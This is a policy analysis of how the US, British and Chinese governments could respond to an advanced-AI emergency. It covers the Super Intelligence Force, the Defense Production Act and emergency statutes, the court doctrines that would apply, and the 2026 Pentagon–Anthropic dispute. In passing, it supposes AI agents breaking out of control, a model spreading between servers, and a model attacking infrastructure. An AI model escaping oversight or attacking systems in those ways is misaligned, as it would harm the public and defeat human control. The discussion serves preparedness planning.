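Having a Pentagon official design the system also has a drawback. The Defense Department can protect secrets, but it also buys AI, and a company negotiating a contract may hesitate to report recent failures to its customer. Barring officials from using incident reports in purchasing decisions might make companies more candid, as the Y2K liability law did.

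### What the Force can and cannot do

The Force can call meetings, draft procedures and advise the president, but it cannot fine a company, demand its records or stop a model. Its members can still use the powers of their own offices, which in Ferguson's case include investigating companies that deceive consumers. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. That could change, since the charter reportedly includes the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the government, and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering one.

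Until then it relies on pressure, which has had some effect. On December 3, members met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The dates make the companies' promises easier to check, but the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, and missing a deadline would bring embarrassment but no penalty.

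At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". So the Force is already helping to tell the public how dangerous a new capability is. The public will have reason to believe such statements only if the agencies behind them have run their own tests.

Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. Her point about durability is hard to answer because nobody knows when the work of managing advanced AI will end. Koskinen's Y2K council also relied on a president's order, but it had a fixed job that ended in 2000.

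### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of October 13, and the department announced it on November 5. Its members will coordinate criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, sort out overlapping investigations, and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review.

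If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review identifies no separate approval requirement but predicts that the extra step will slow investigations. ExecutiveGov reports that the memorandum directs officials to avoid such delays, and that prosecutors can skip the notice if there is an imminent threat to the public or a risk of losing evidence. A playbook should repeat that exception where prosecutors can find it quickly in an emergency.

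The new body absorbed the department's task force for challenging state AI laws. Stephen Weiss, one of its leaders, has talked of strengthening routine reporting on AI risks, and California's SB 53 already requires such reports. The department could end up asking companies for more information while suing a state whose law requires them to provide it.

Prosecution would also be of little use in the first hours of a loss of control. A prosecutor can charge a person who steals model weights but not the model itself, and for most serious crimes the government would have to show what a person knew or intended. Clayton says of companies, "If your product does that, you are responsible." That policy is clear, but courts would still have to find a law that the company broke.

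### Britain: a lead department and COBR

In Britain, the department that handles a subject in normal times also leads on it in a crisis. Health ministers lead on an epidemic and energy ministers on a power failure. For AI the obvious lead is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes AI policy and contains the AI Security Institute. But if an AI system disabled bank payments, the crisis would at first look like the Treasury's responsibility, and a deliberate attack would look like the Home Office's. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, can advise on who should lead when this is unclear.

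When a crisis is too big for one department, ministers and officials meet in COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it, and the membership changes with the crisis. COBR has no legal powers, so ministers carry out its decisions using their own departments' powers.

Covid-19 showed how relying on a lead department can fail. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired COBR's first meeting on the virus in January 2020, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair one until March. Hallett's inquiry concluded that a single department could not prepare for an emergency that affects the whole of society, and recommended that the Cabinet Office take over that task. The government strengthened the Cabinet Office's role but kept the lead departments. Hallett's criticism would apply at least as well if AI agents spread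 through banks, hospitals and power companies in the same week.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 supplies the legal powers. Part 1 requires local councils, the emergency services and health bodies to assess risks and make plans, and requires utilities and transport companies to cooperate with them. Neither duty applies to AI companies. Part 2 lets the government make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament, for example to seize property or forbid an activity. Ministers must show that an emergency threatening serious damage has happened or is about to happen, that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

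Under Part 2, a minister could probably order a British data centre to disconnect a model that was attacking the water supply. Alarming test results alone would probably not justify such an order. Most of the leading companies are American, and British ministers cannot shut down a data centre in Virginia. Ministers did not use Part 2 even for Covid-19, so the first to use it for AI would have to learn how it works during the crisis.

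The AI Security Institute knows more about frontier models than any other British public body, but it is not a regulator and cannot give orders to companies. In an emergency, its staff would advise ministers, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, would help the victims. The institute's tests could also produce the first warning, which is a good reason to agree now whom its duty staff should call.

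### China: AI in the national emergency plan

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025 that names AI security incidents among the dangers officials must watch for. The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public security, with four grades of severity. County officials lead the response to the mildest grade, city officials to the next, and provincial officials to the two most serious. National leaders step in when a province cannot cope.

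This arrangement works better for a flood than for a runaway AI agent, which could move between servers in several provinces within minutes and fall under no county's jurisdiction. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, would probably play a central role from the start.

In 2025 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a voluntary emergency response guide for providers of generative AI services. It sorts incidents by severity and covers the stages from preparation and monitoring to a review afterwards. Because the guide concerns services, it offers less help with an unreleased model that escapes during a test. Chinese companies do have binding duties on cyber incidents in general. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within an hour, and most other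 network operators within four hours.

With its one-hour deadline, the Chinese government should therefore hear of an attack sooner than the American one, unless a local official or company manager is afraid to report it. In early 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, even though China had built a national system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003.

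### An intelligence chief, a civilian or the White House?

The Super Intelligence Force is a mixture, chaired by an intelligence chief and with a direct line to the White House. The case for putting intelligence officials in charge is strongest when a foreign state is involved. Evidence that China had stolen a model, for example, would be secret, and the NSA has some of the government's best hackers. But the Director of National Intelligence has no authority over hospitals, police forces or power companies, and many Americans would object to spy agencies directing a response at home. Intelligence officers also tend to say little in order to protect their sources, while other AI companies may need a warning within the hour. Clayton, who was a federal prosecutor and headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, knows the civilian side better than most people in his post, but the next director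 may not.

A civilian agency such as CISA can publish warnings, work openly with local officials and answer to Congress, but it lacks authority over other departments. The head of CISA cannot tell the Pentagon to stop an operation that would alert the attacker, and may have to wait for access to the intelligence needed to understand what is happening.

A coordinator in the White House can settle such a dispute with one phone call, as long as everyone believes the coordinator speaks for the president. Koskinen had that advantage in 1998. But White House staff are few, and most leave when the president does. Politics can also affect their advice. An adviser whose president has promised not to slow AI down may hesitate to recommend doing so.

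A better default than choosing the lead by cause, with intelligence agencies leading against a foreign state and civilians against an accident, is for a civilian agency to lead from the first hour. The cause may not be clear at first. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, players spent the first turn without knowing who or what had attacked. Victims need the same help whoever is responsible, and a White House coordinator could settle disputes and transfer the lead if investigators found that a foreign state was involved. If this default turned out to be wrong, the government would lose some time, which is a smaller risk than starting a war by treating an accident as a Chinese attack.

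### Staff, and the government's own use of AI

All of these arrangements need people who understand the models. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned in June 2026 of a gap between the administration's AI policy and its ability to carry it out, which he blamed partly on a "talent exodus." The Biden administration had hired more than 250 AI specialists by late 2024, but the Trump administration's dismissals in early 2025 fell hardest on recent hires, who have the least job protection. Replacing them is difficult because the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 and leading AI companies offer several times that.

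In December 2025, Kupor's personnel office announced a partial remedy, the US Tech Force, which would hire about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for terms of around two years. They could modernise a department's computers, but few would have trained a frontier model, and investigating one would require people with that experience.

Another remedy is a government expert reserve, which Trump called for in a national security memorandum in June 2026, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*. Engineers could keep their ordinary jobs and report for duty in a crisis, as military reservists do. Security clearances can take months, so officials would have to arrange them beforehand. They would also need a rule on conflicts of interest, because Google would have good reason to object if the best person to examine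 its runaway model worked for OpenAI.

The same memorandum tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI faster. There is a serious argument that this is useful preparation. Suppose a company hands over the records of a thousand agents that worked for a week before they broke out. Ten analysts might need months to read them, while a good AI tool could pick out the important messages the same afternoon. If attackers and companies both work at that speed, officials who do everything by hand will base their decisions on outdated information.

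Adopting these tools also creates risks. An investigator could end up using a copy of the model under suspicion, and staff who rely on a tool may stop noticing its mistakes. A department that can't function without one company's model will also hesitate to order that company to switch it off. The memorandum partly addresses these risks by requiring national security agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, build highly secure computing facilities and keep commanders and agency heads responsible for decisions made with AI. The health and labor officials who would handle an epidemic or mass layoffs gain the least from it, because it doesn't cover their agencies. Agencies that adopt these tools should also rehearse a crisis with them switched off.

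## What can a president compel by law?

Any government order that binds an AI company needs a basis in law. Lawyers usually start with four statutes, all passed before frontier models existed: the Defense Production Act (DPA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 and the National Emergencies Act.

Suppose an American company tells officials that a model still in training can already break into well-defended networks and does most of the company's AI research. The president wants to see the test results, give the government's cyber defenders priority access to the model, and halt the training run for 30 days while officials assess the danger. If the company declined, government lawyers would have to find legal authority for each order separately.

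### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War so that the armed forces would get steel and tanks ahead of civilian customers. Three of its original seven parts remain in force, and they grant several quite different powers.

Under section 101, the president can require that a defense contract "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". The president can also make any capable company accept the contract, for which the government pays the normal price. The Defense Department uses priority orders and related powers routinely, more than 300,000 times a year according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021). A company that receives a priority order can pass the priority on to its suppliers, so an AI company with one could move ahead of other customers for rented chips.

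The same section lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation can include a directive to stop making a product or to leave a facility unused. Presidents seldom use this power, though in April 2020 federal officials used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

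Title III of the Act lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of something the country needs for its defense. He must first determine, among other things, that industry will not provide it in time without help. Title III cannot force a company to take part, but the president could use it to pay for better protection of model weights or for spare electrical transformers.

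Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and issue subpoenas. The president can use these powers to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The official in charge must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose and check that no other agency already has adequate data.

Competitors who agree to cut output or share plans would normally risk an antitrust case. Section 708 gives them a legal defense if they do so under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the attorney general has approved. Trump invoked this power for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Pentagon official responsible said he had been working on the agreement since around September, so officials who wanted one for AI companies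 would have to start long before a crisis.

Most recent uses of the DPA have involved money, and many have involved energy. In April 2026 Trump signed determinations that natural gas capacity and grid equipment, such as transformers and transmission lines, were essential to national defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department then set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and up to $50 million for transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. Data centers stand to benefit too, because they need the same lines and transformers.

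A person who deliberately disobeys a priority order or a demand for information faces a fine of at most $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a leading AI company, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. Courts can also order a company to comply.

Most of these powers are due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a short-term funding law, which Trump signed on September 2 according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The new date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the final law extended defense production authorities. Congress might attach a longer extension to the annual defense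 authorization bill, which negotiators were still working on in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

If Congress missed the date, the president would lose the power to issue priority orders, allocate supplies, offer finance or demand information under the Act. Voluntary agreements would remain available because they are among the few provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Act lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025, so a playbook that relies on section 705 should name a substitute.

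### How far does "national defense" extend?

A president can use the DPA's powers only for the "national defense", and lawyers disagree about how much of AI that phrase covers. The legal definition includes military production and homeland security, and Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the September 11 attacks.

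Baker, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, reads the Act broadly. On his reading, AI depends on hardware, data, talent and computing capacity, all of which the government can survey, finance or put to defense use first. He thinks that in a crisis officials might claim priority access to cloud computing or steer electricity to server farms. He would reserve the allocation power for an emergency such as a war, or an "AI breakout" that gave another country a decisive advantage. But he wants the debate to happen early, so that companies know what to expect and Congress can fill any gaps. His model is the Biden administration's use of the Act for Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, when officials consulted manufacturers before using priority orders to help Merck produce a competitor's vaccine.

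In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) reads the Defense Production Act narrowly. She argues that Congress gave the president these powers to secure the supply of particular goods, and that Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on their models did not serve that purpose. It demanded information about harms that had not yet happened, and about matters such as discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content. She also objects to Trump's 2020 order keeping meat plants open and to Biden's use of the Act for baby formula, because shoppers could buy other food and other brands. She accepts the vaccine orders because vaccines had no substitute.

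The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* goes further and argues that nobody had shown AI to be vital to defense. Part of its evidence was a $5 million prize, then unclaimed, for an AI model that could match a gold medallist at the Math Olympiad. That argument is now weak, because AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 and the armed forces now use commercial models. The paper's objection to unlimited presidential discretion still stands, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

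Even on Mehra's reading, the company in the invented case has a problem, because the definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems and she accepts that national security covers cyberattacks on power grids. Protecting the grid from a model that can break into it is much more closely linked to national defense than labeling AI-generated pictures is. Officials would still have to show that the specific power they were using covered their specific demand. Here the narrow reading is more persuasive, because a law about getting supplies to the government does not obviously let the government stop a company from making something.

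Judges have had few chances to settle the question. Baker notes that there has been surprisingly little litigation over the Act and that most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. Companies usually have no reason to sue, because they are being paid.

### The emergency statutes

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency but grants the president no powers of its own. A declaration gives him access to more than 100 special powers that Congress has placed in other laws. He has to name the powers he means to use, publish the declaration and notify Congress. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Most of the Defense Production Act can be used without a declaration, which is one reason officials turn to it first.

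The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, requires the president to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and can demand records of those dealings. Presidents use the law mainly for sanctions, but the Commerce Department also relied on it in January 2024 when it proposed requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who were training large AI models.

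IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials," so a president can't use it to regulate their import or export, directly or indirectly, whatever the format. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly on this ground. Whether model weights qualify is uncertain. The exemption lists compact disks and films, and weights are digital files too, but people use them to do work rather than read them. The exemption also doesn't cover some items that export-control law already restricts.

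Section 706 of the Communications Act, which has a reputation as an "internet kill switch", lets the president close radio stations or take control of them once he proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. For wire communication, which includes most of the internet, he must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. He can then close "any facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control, and must compensate the owners. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor.

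Ball and Frazier dismiss both IEEPA and the Communications Act as a basis for making American companies submit models for review, because they think courts would probably reject the stretched interpretations this would require. That seems right for an ordinary review before release, but the hypothetical case is an emergency, and each order raises a different question.

### Three orders to one company

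| Authority | Hand over test results | Give priority access | Halt training for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Best fit, under section 705 | Best fit, under section 101 | Closest fit if the company is wholly domestic, through allocation of scarce chips |
| IEEPA | Only for dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Poor fit | Possible if a foreigner has an interest in the property |
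| Communications Act, section 706 | None | Only priority for messages on public networks in wartime | Could cut a data center's outside links under a threat of war |
| National Emergencies Act | No power of its own | No power of its own | No power of its own |

The president's legal authority is strongest for demanding test results. Section 705 covers reports and records from "any person", and the government used it this way in early 2024. The order's purpose is its weak point, because officials normally use industry studies to ask many firms what they can produce, whereas here they would ask one firm about one model. They could strengthen the order by asking the other leading companies the same questions and stating how the answers bear on the defense of critical infrastructure. They should request only the results of tests the company has already run, because section 705 covers information,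 and an order to run new tests or hand over the model for officials to test would demand a service or the product itself.

Baker quotes President George H. W. Bush, who warned when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992 that in peacetime the section "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who own and work in businesses. The Act lets companies ask officials to keep what they submit confidential, but the president can override that protection if he decides secrecy would harm the national defense.

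If the company had already released the model, an order for priority access would be unremarkable. The government would pay the usual price and be served before other customers. But the model in the invented case is unfinished, and the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Commerce could change its rule, but doing so over a weekend would be hard. The company could also argue that access on special terms, such as without its usual safeguards, is a different product from the one it sells. The same question arose in February 2026, when the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

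A priority order does not transfer ownership either. The original DPA let the president requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Officials who wanted to take the weights from the company would need another law.

The halt is the hardest order to justify. Under the DPA, government lawyers would probably argue that advanced chips are scarce and that the government needs the company's chips for 30 days to find and repair flaws in the power grid. If that were true, the argument might succeed, because the allocation rules cover orders to stop production or divert a facility. It would be much weaker if the chips sat idle, because the real reason for the halt would then be that the model was dangerous, and the DPA deals with shortages. A court might reject the order if the official reason seemed contrived, as the Supreme Court did in 2019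 with a Commerce Department decision about the census.

IEEPA's wording is better suited to a halt, since it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the use of property and freeze it during an investigation. However, it covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An order to stop a training run would have a solid basis if the run used a foreign company's data center or a foreign government had secretly paid for it. If Chinese spies had broken into the company's network, the threat would come from abroad but the model would still be American property. The Treasury defines a foreign "interest" very broadly, and leading AI companies have foreign investors. But a shareholder owns shares, not the company's chips, so a court might well refuse to treat every firm with an overseas investor as partly foreign property.

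Section 706 would let the president disconnect a data center from outside networks if he proclaimed a threat of war. Training might continue, because the chips inside the building can exchange data without an outside connection. The proclamation could also do more damage than the training run, because foreign governments would ask which country the United States expected to fight. The section would make more sense against agents that were already spreading between networks, as in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise.

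The government would then have to either ask the company to stop or ask Congress for a new law. A voluntary agreement under section 708 might help persuade the company, because a company is more likely to pause if its rivals do, and rivals who agree on a pause would otherwise risk an antitrust suit. Any AI company could refuse to join, but officials could still negotiate the text during a calm period and leave only the start date blank.

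### What the courts would ask

Harry Truman faced a similar problem in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his Commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. At the time, the DPA still allowed the president to requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too slow and relied on his constitutional powers instead. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

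Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case is still the usual guide to presidential power. A president is strongest when he acts with the approval of Congress. Where Congress has been silent, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and whether he has the power may depend on events. He is weakest when he acts against what Congress has decided, because he can then rely only on his own constitutional powers.

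The demand for test results would have Congress's approval if a court accepted that section 705 covers it. To defend the halt, the government would point out that Congress has never forbidden such an order and has given presidents broad powers over industry in emergencies. The company would answer that Congress chose particular powers, withdrew the one that let presidents seize property, and has not passed an AI licensing law despite discussing the subject for years. The company probably has the better argument, unless the danger is so immediate that judges hesitate to second-guess the president.

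The company could also invoke the major questions doctrine. Under this rule, which the Supreme Court has applied with growing force since 2021, the government needs clear permission from Congress before it uses an old law to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. In 2023 the court used it to strike down Biden's cancellation of student debt, even though he relied on a law about national emergencies. A 30-day halt at one company might not be significant enough, but judges also consider how much power the government is claiming, and a power to stop any AI training run in the country would qualify.

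The most recent test came after Trump used IEEPA to impose emergency tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the power to "regulate" importation did not include a power to tax it. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that no president had read the law that way in about half a century. Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. The court's three liberals reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text, and the three dissenters thought the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs.

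Lawyers on either side of the hypothetical case can use this ruling. Opponents of a halt under the DPA can cite it against finding large new powers in old, general words, as such a halt would require. Supporters of a halt can point out that the justices did not question the powers that IEEPA spells out, such as blocking a transaction or prohibiting the use of foreign property. A halt aimed at a foreign-owned data center would rest directly on that wording. The vote also suggests that the government would do better if it could show a real foreign threat, since three justices were ready to give the president more latitude in foreign affairs.

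The strength of a free-speech challenge would depend on the order. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some settings, as in the encryption cases of the 1990s, and a company might argue that a model's answers are its own expression. That argument would be strong against an order to change a model's answers about politics, but weaker against a confidential demand for test results, because companies routinely give regulators private reports. An order to halt training falls between the two. The government would say that it was regulating the use of machines, and the company would reply that the machines were being used to create a system that produces speech.

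In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices gave weight to national security, but they were reviewing an Act of Congress supported by a long record. A president who acted overnight on one company's test results would have neither an Act of Congress nor a long record to support the action.

Property claims are more likely to make an order expensive than to stop it. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court has held that revealing a company's trade secrets can count as a taking if officials had promised to keep them confidential, and test results could contain trade secrets. A temporary halt would probably not be a taking in itself, because in 2002 the court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically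 a taking. A company that lost its lead to a rival during the 30-day halt would surely sue anyway, and the government might prefer to offer compensation in the order.

Acting first gives a president an advantage, because a short order can expire before the Supreme Court rules on it. The Court decided the steel case in less than eight weeks, which was very fast, but a 30-day halt would have ended by then. A district judge, however, can block an order within a day or two, as one did with the TikTok restrictions in September 2020, hours before they took effect. The government would be far better placed at that first hearing if its lawyers had already prepared the order, the evidence and the reply to the company's likely objections.

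### How Congress could keep emergency powers temporary

In November 1979 Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the American hostages in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, and it is still in force, along with dozens of others. Most of these support sanctions that members of both parties favour, so a long emergency is not always an abuse. The concern is that a president can keep a power for decades after the reason for it has changed, without anyone having to vote on it.

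The original National Emergencies Act let a majority in both houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not make such decisions without giving the president a chance to veto them. Since then, Congress has in practice needed two-thirds of each house to end an emergency against the president's wishes. Trump vetoed two resolutions in 2019 that would have ended his emergency at the Mexican border. Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but he had already planned to let it expire a month later.

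The DPA raises the same worry, although a president can mostly use it without any declaration. Congress wrote it for the Korean War, and the government now uses it to fund power lines in Virginia. Roll Call reports that Republicans set aside $1 billion for the Act in 2025 without specifying in the law what the money was for, and that officials announced several of the resulting projects in closely fought districts shortly before the November elections. The budget rules Republicans were using discouraged such detail, and some of the projects may be sensible. An AI emergency could leave officials with the same kind of discretion after it ends. A president who had gained the power to decide which companies could train large models could use it for many purposes unrelated to safety.

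The simplest of several proposed remedies is to make emergencies expire by default. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would have ended a new emergency after 30 days unless both houses voted to continue it, and would then have required a fresh vote each year. But the bill exempted emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone, the law a president would probably invoke over a foreign AI threat. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has a stricter limit of seven days.

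A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would limit the DPA by allowing priority orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, and it would extend most of the DPA until September 2031. The condition is less strict than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself. It might encourage him to declare more of them, or to rely on an old one still in effect.

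A similar amendment from June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), adds a time limit. The president could not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, though he could add up to 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that national defense required it. This would constrain a permanent rationing system for chips, but a year is a very long time in AI. The National Taxpayers Union wants tighter limits, especially on novel uses. Under its proposal, presidents could act alone where the link to defense is direct, but any new interpretation of the Act would expire or need a vote in Congress.

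That distinction would suit AI well. A priority order for cyber defense is close to what the Act has always covered and could go ahead without a vote. An order to halt a training run would be new, so it could lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved an extension. The relevant committees would receive the evidence within a day or two, in secret if necessary. A president could voluntarily write these terms into the order, which would improve its chances in court. Congress would still need to be able to meet and vote during a cyberattack.

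Expiry dates also create risks. The DPA lapsed from October 1990 until August 1991, so it was not in force during the Gulf War. Mehra records that the first President Bush issued an executive order to imitate some of its provisions, the kind of improvisation emergency laws are supposed to prevent. An enemy, or an AI company trying to avoid an order, could read the date in the statute and plan around it. Congress could reduce these risks by keeping the basic powers in permanent law and putting a short expiry date on each order issued under them.

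## What happened when the US government tried to force an AI company's hand?

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, its AI model. Anthropic refused. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act (DPA), then barred it from defense work instead. No other recent dispute has tested so directly how far officials can push an AI company, although in an AGI emergency a president would more likely want to restrain a model than to lift its restrictions.

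### The contract and its two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude in offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

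In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his objections in emails to Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. Amodei thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans when they wrote surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

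### An ultimatum with two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the DPA and make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a supply-chain risk.

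Amodei announced on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun to stop using Claude.

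Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the DPA.

### Different terms or a different model?

Whether the DPA could have worked depends on what Hegseth meant to order. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, distinguishes two demands in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

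The Pentagon could have demanded the same Claude without the contractual limits. Its lawyers would have argued that it was ordering an existing product and changing only the terms of sale. The DPA's allocation power would have helped their case, because it lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would have answered that the limits were part of the product, and that it didn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Federal rules also let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favours the government here.

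The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions from the model itself, which looks much more like an order for a new product. Some agencies believe the DPA lets them order goods a company doesn't normally make, but Baker points out that Congress never clearly said so. The government's best argument would be that the DPA defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

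Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The Pentagon would have had a stronger position under the DPA, because the FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps and grants no power to compel production. But Anthropic could have challenged an order to retrain Claude on free-speech grounds, arguing that the order forced the company to express values it rejects.

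Winning the first demand might not have been enough. A new contract removes the old contract's limits, but it doesn't change how the model was trained to behave. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to solve the problem. An officer whose contract allowed every lawful use could meet a similar refusal. If only retraining would remove it, the government would have to rely on the demand with the weaker legal basis.

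### Two laws and two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation lets officials exclude a supplier from sensitive government systems because someone might tamper with its products. Officials have normally applied the label to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
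|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
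| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

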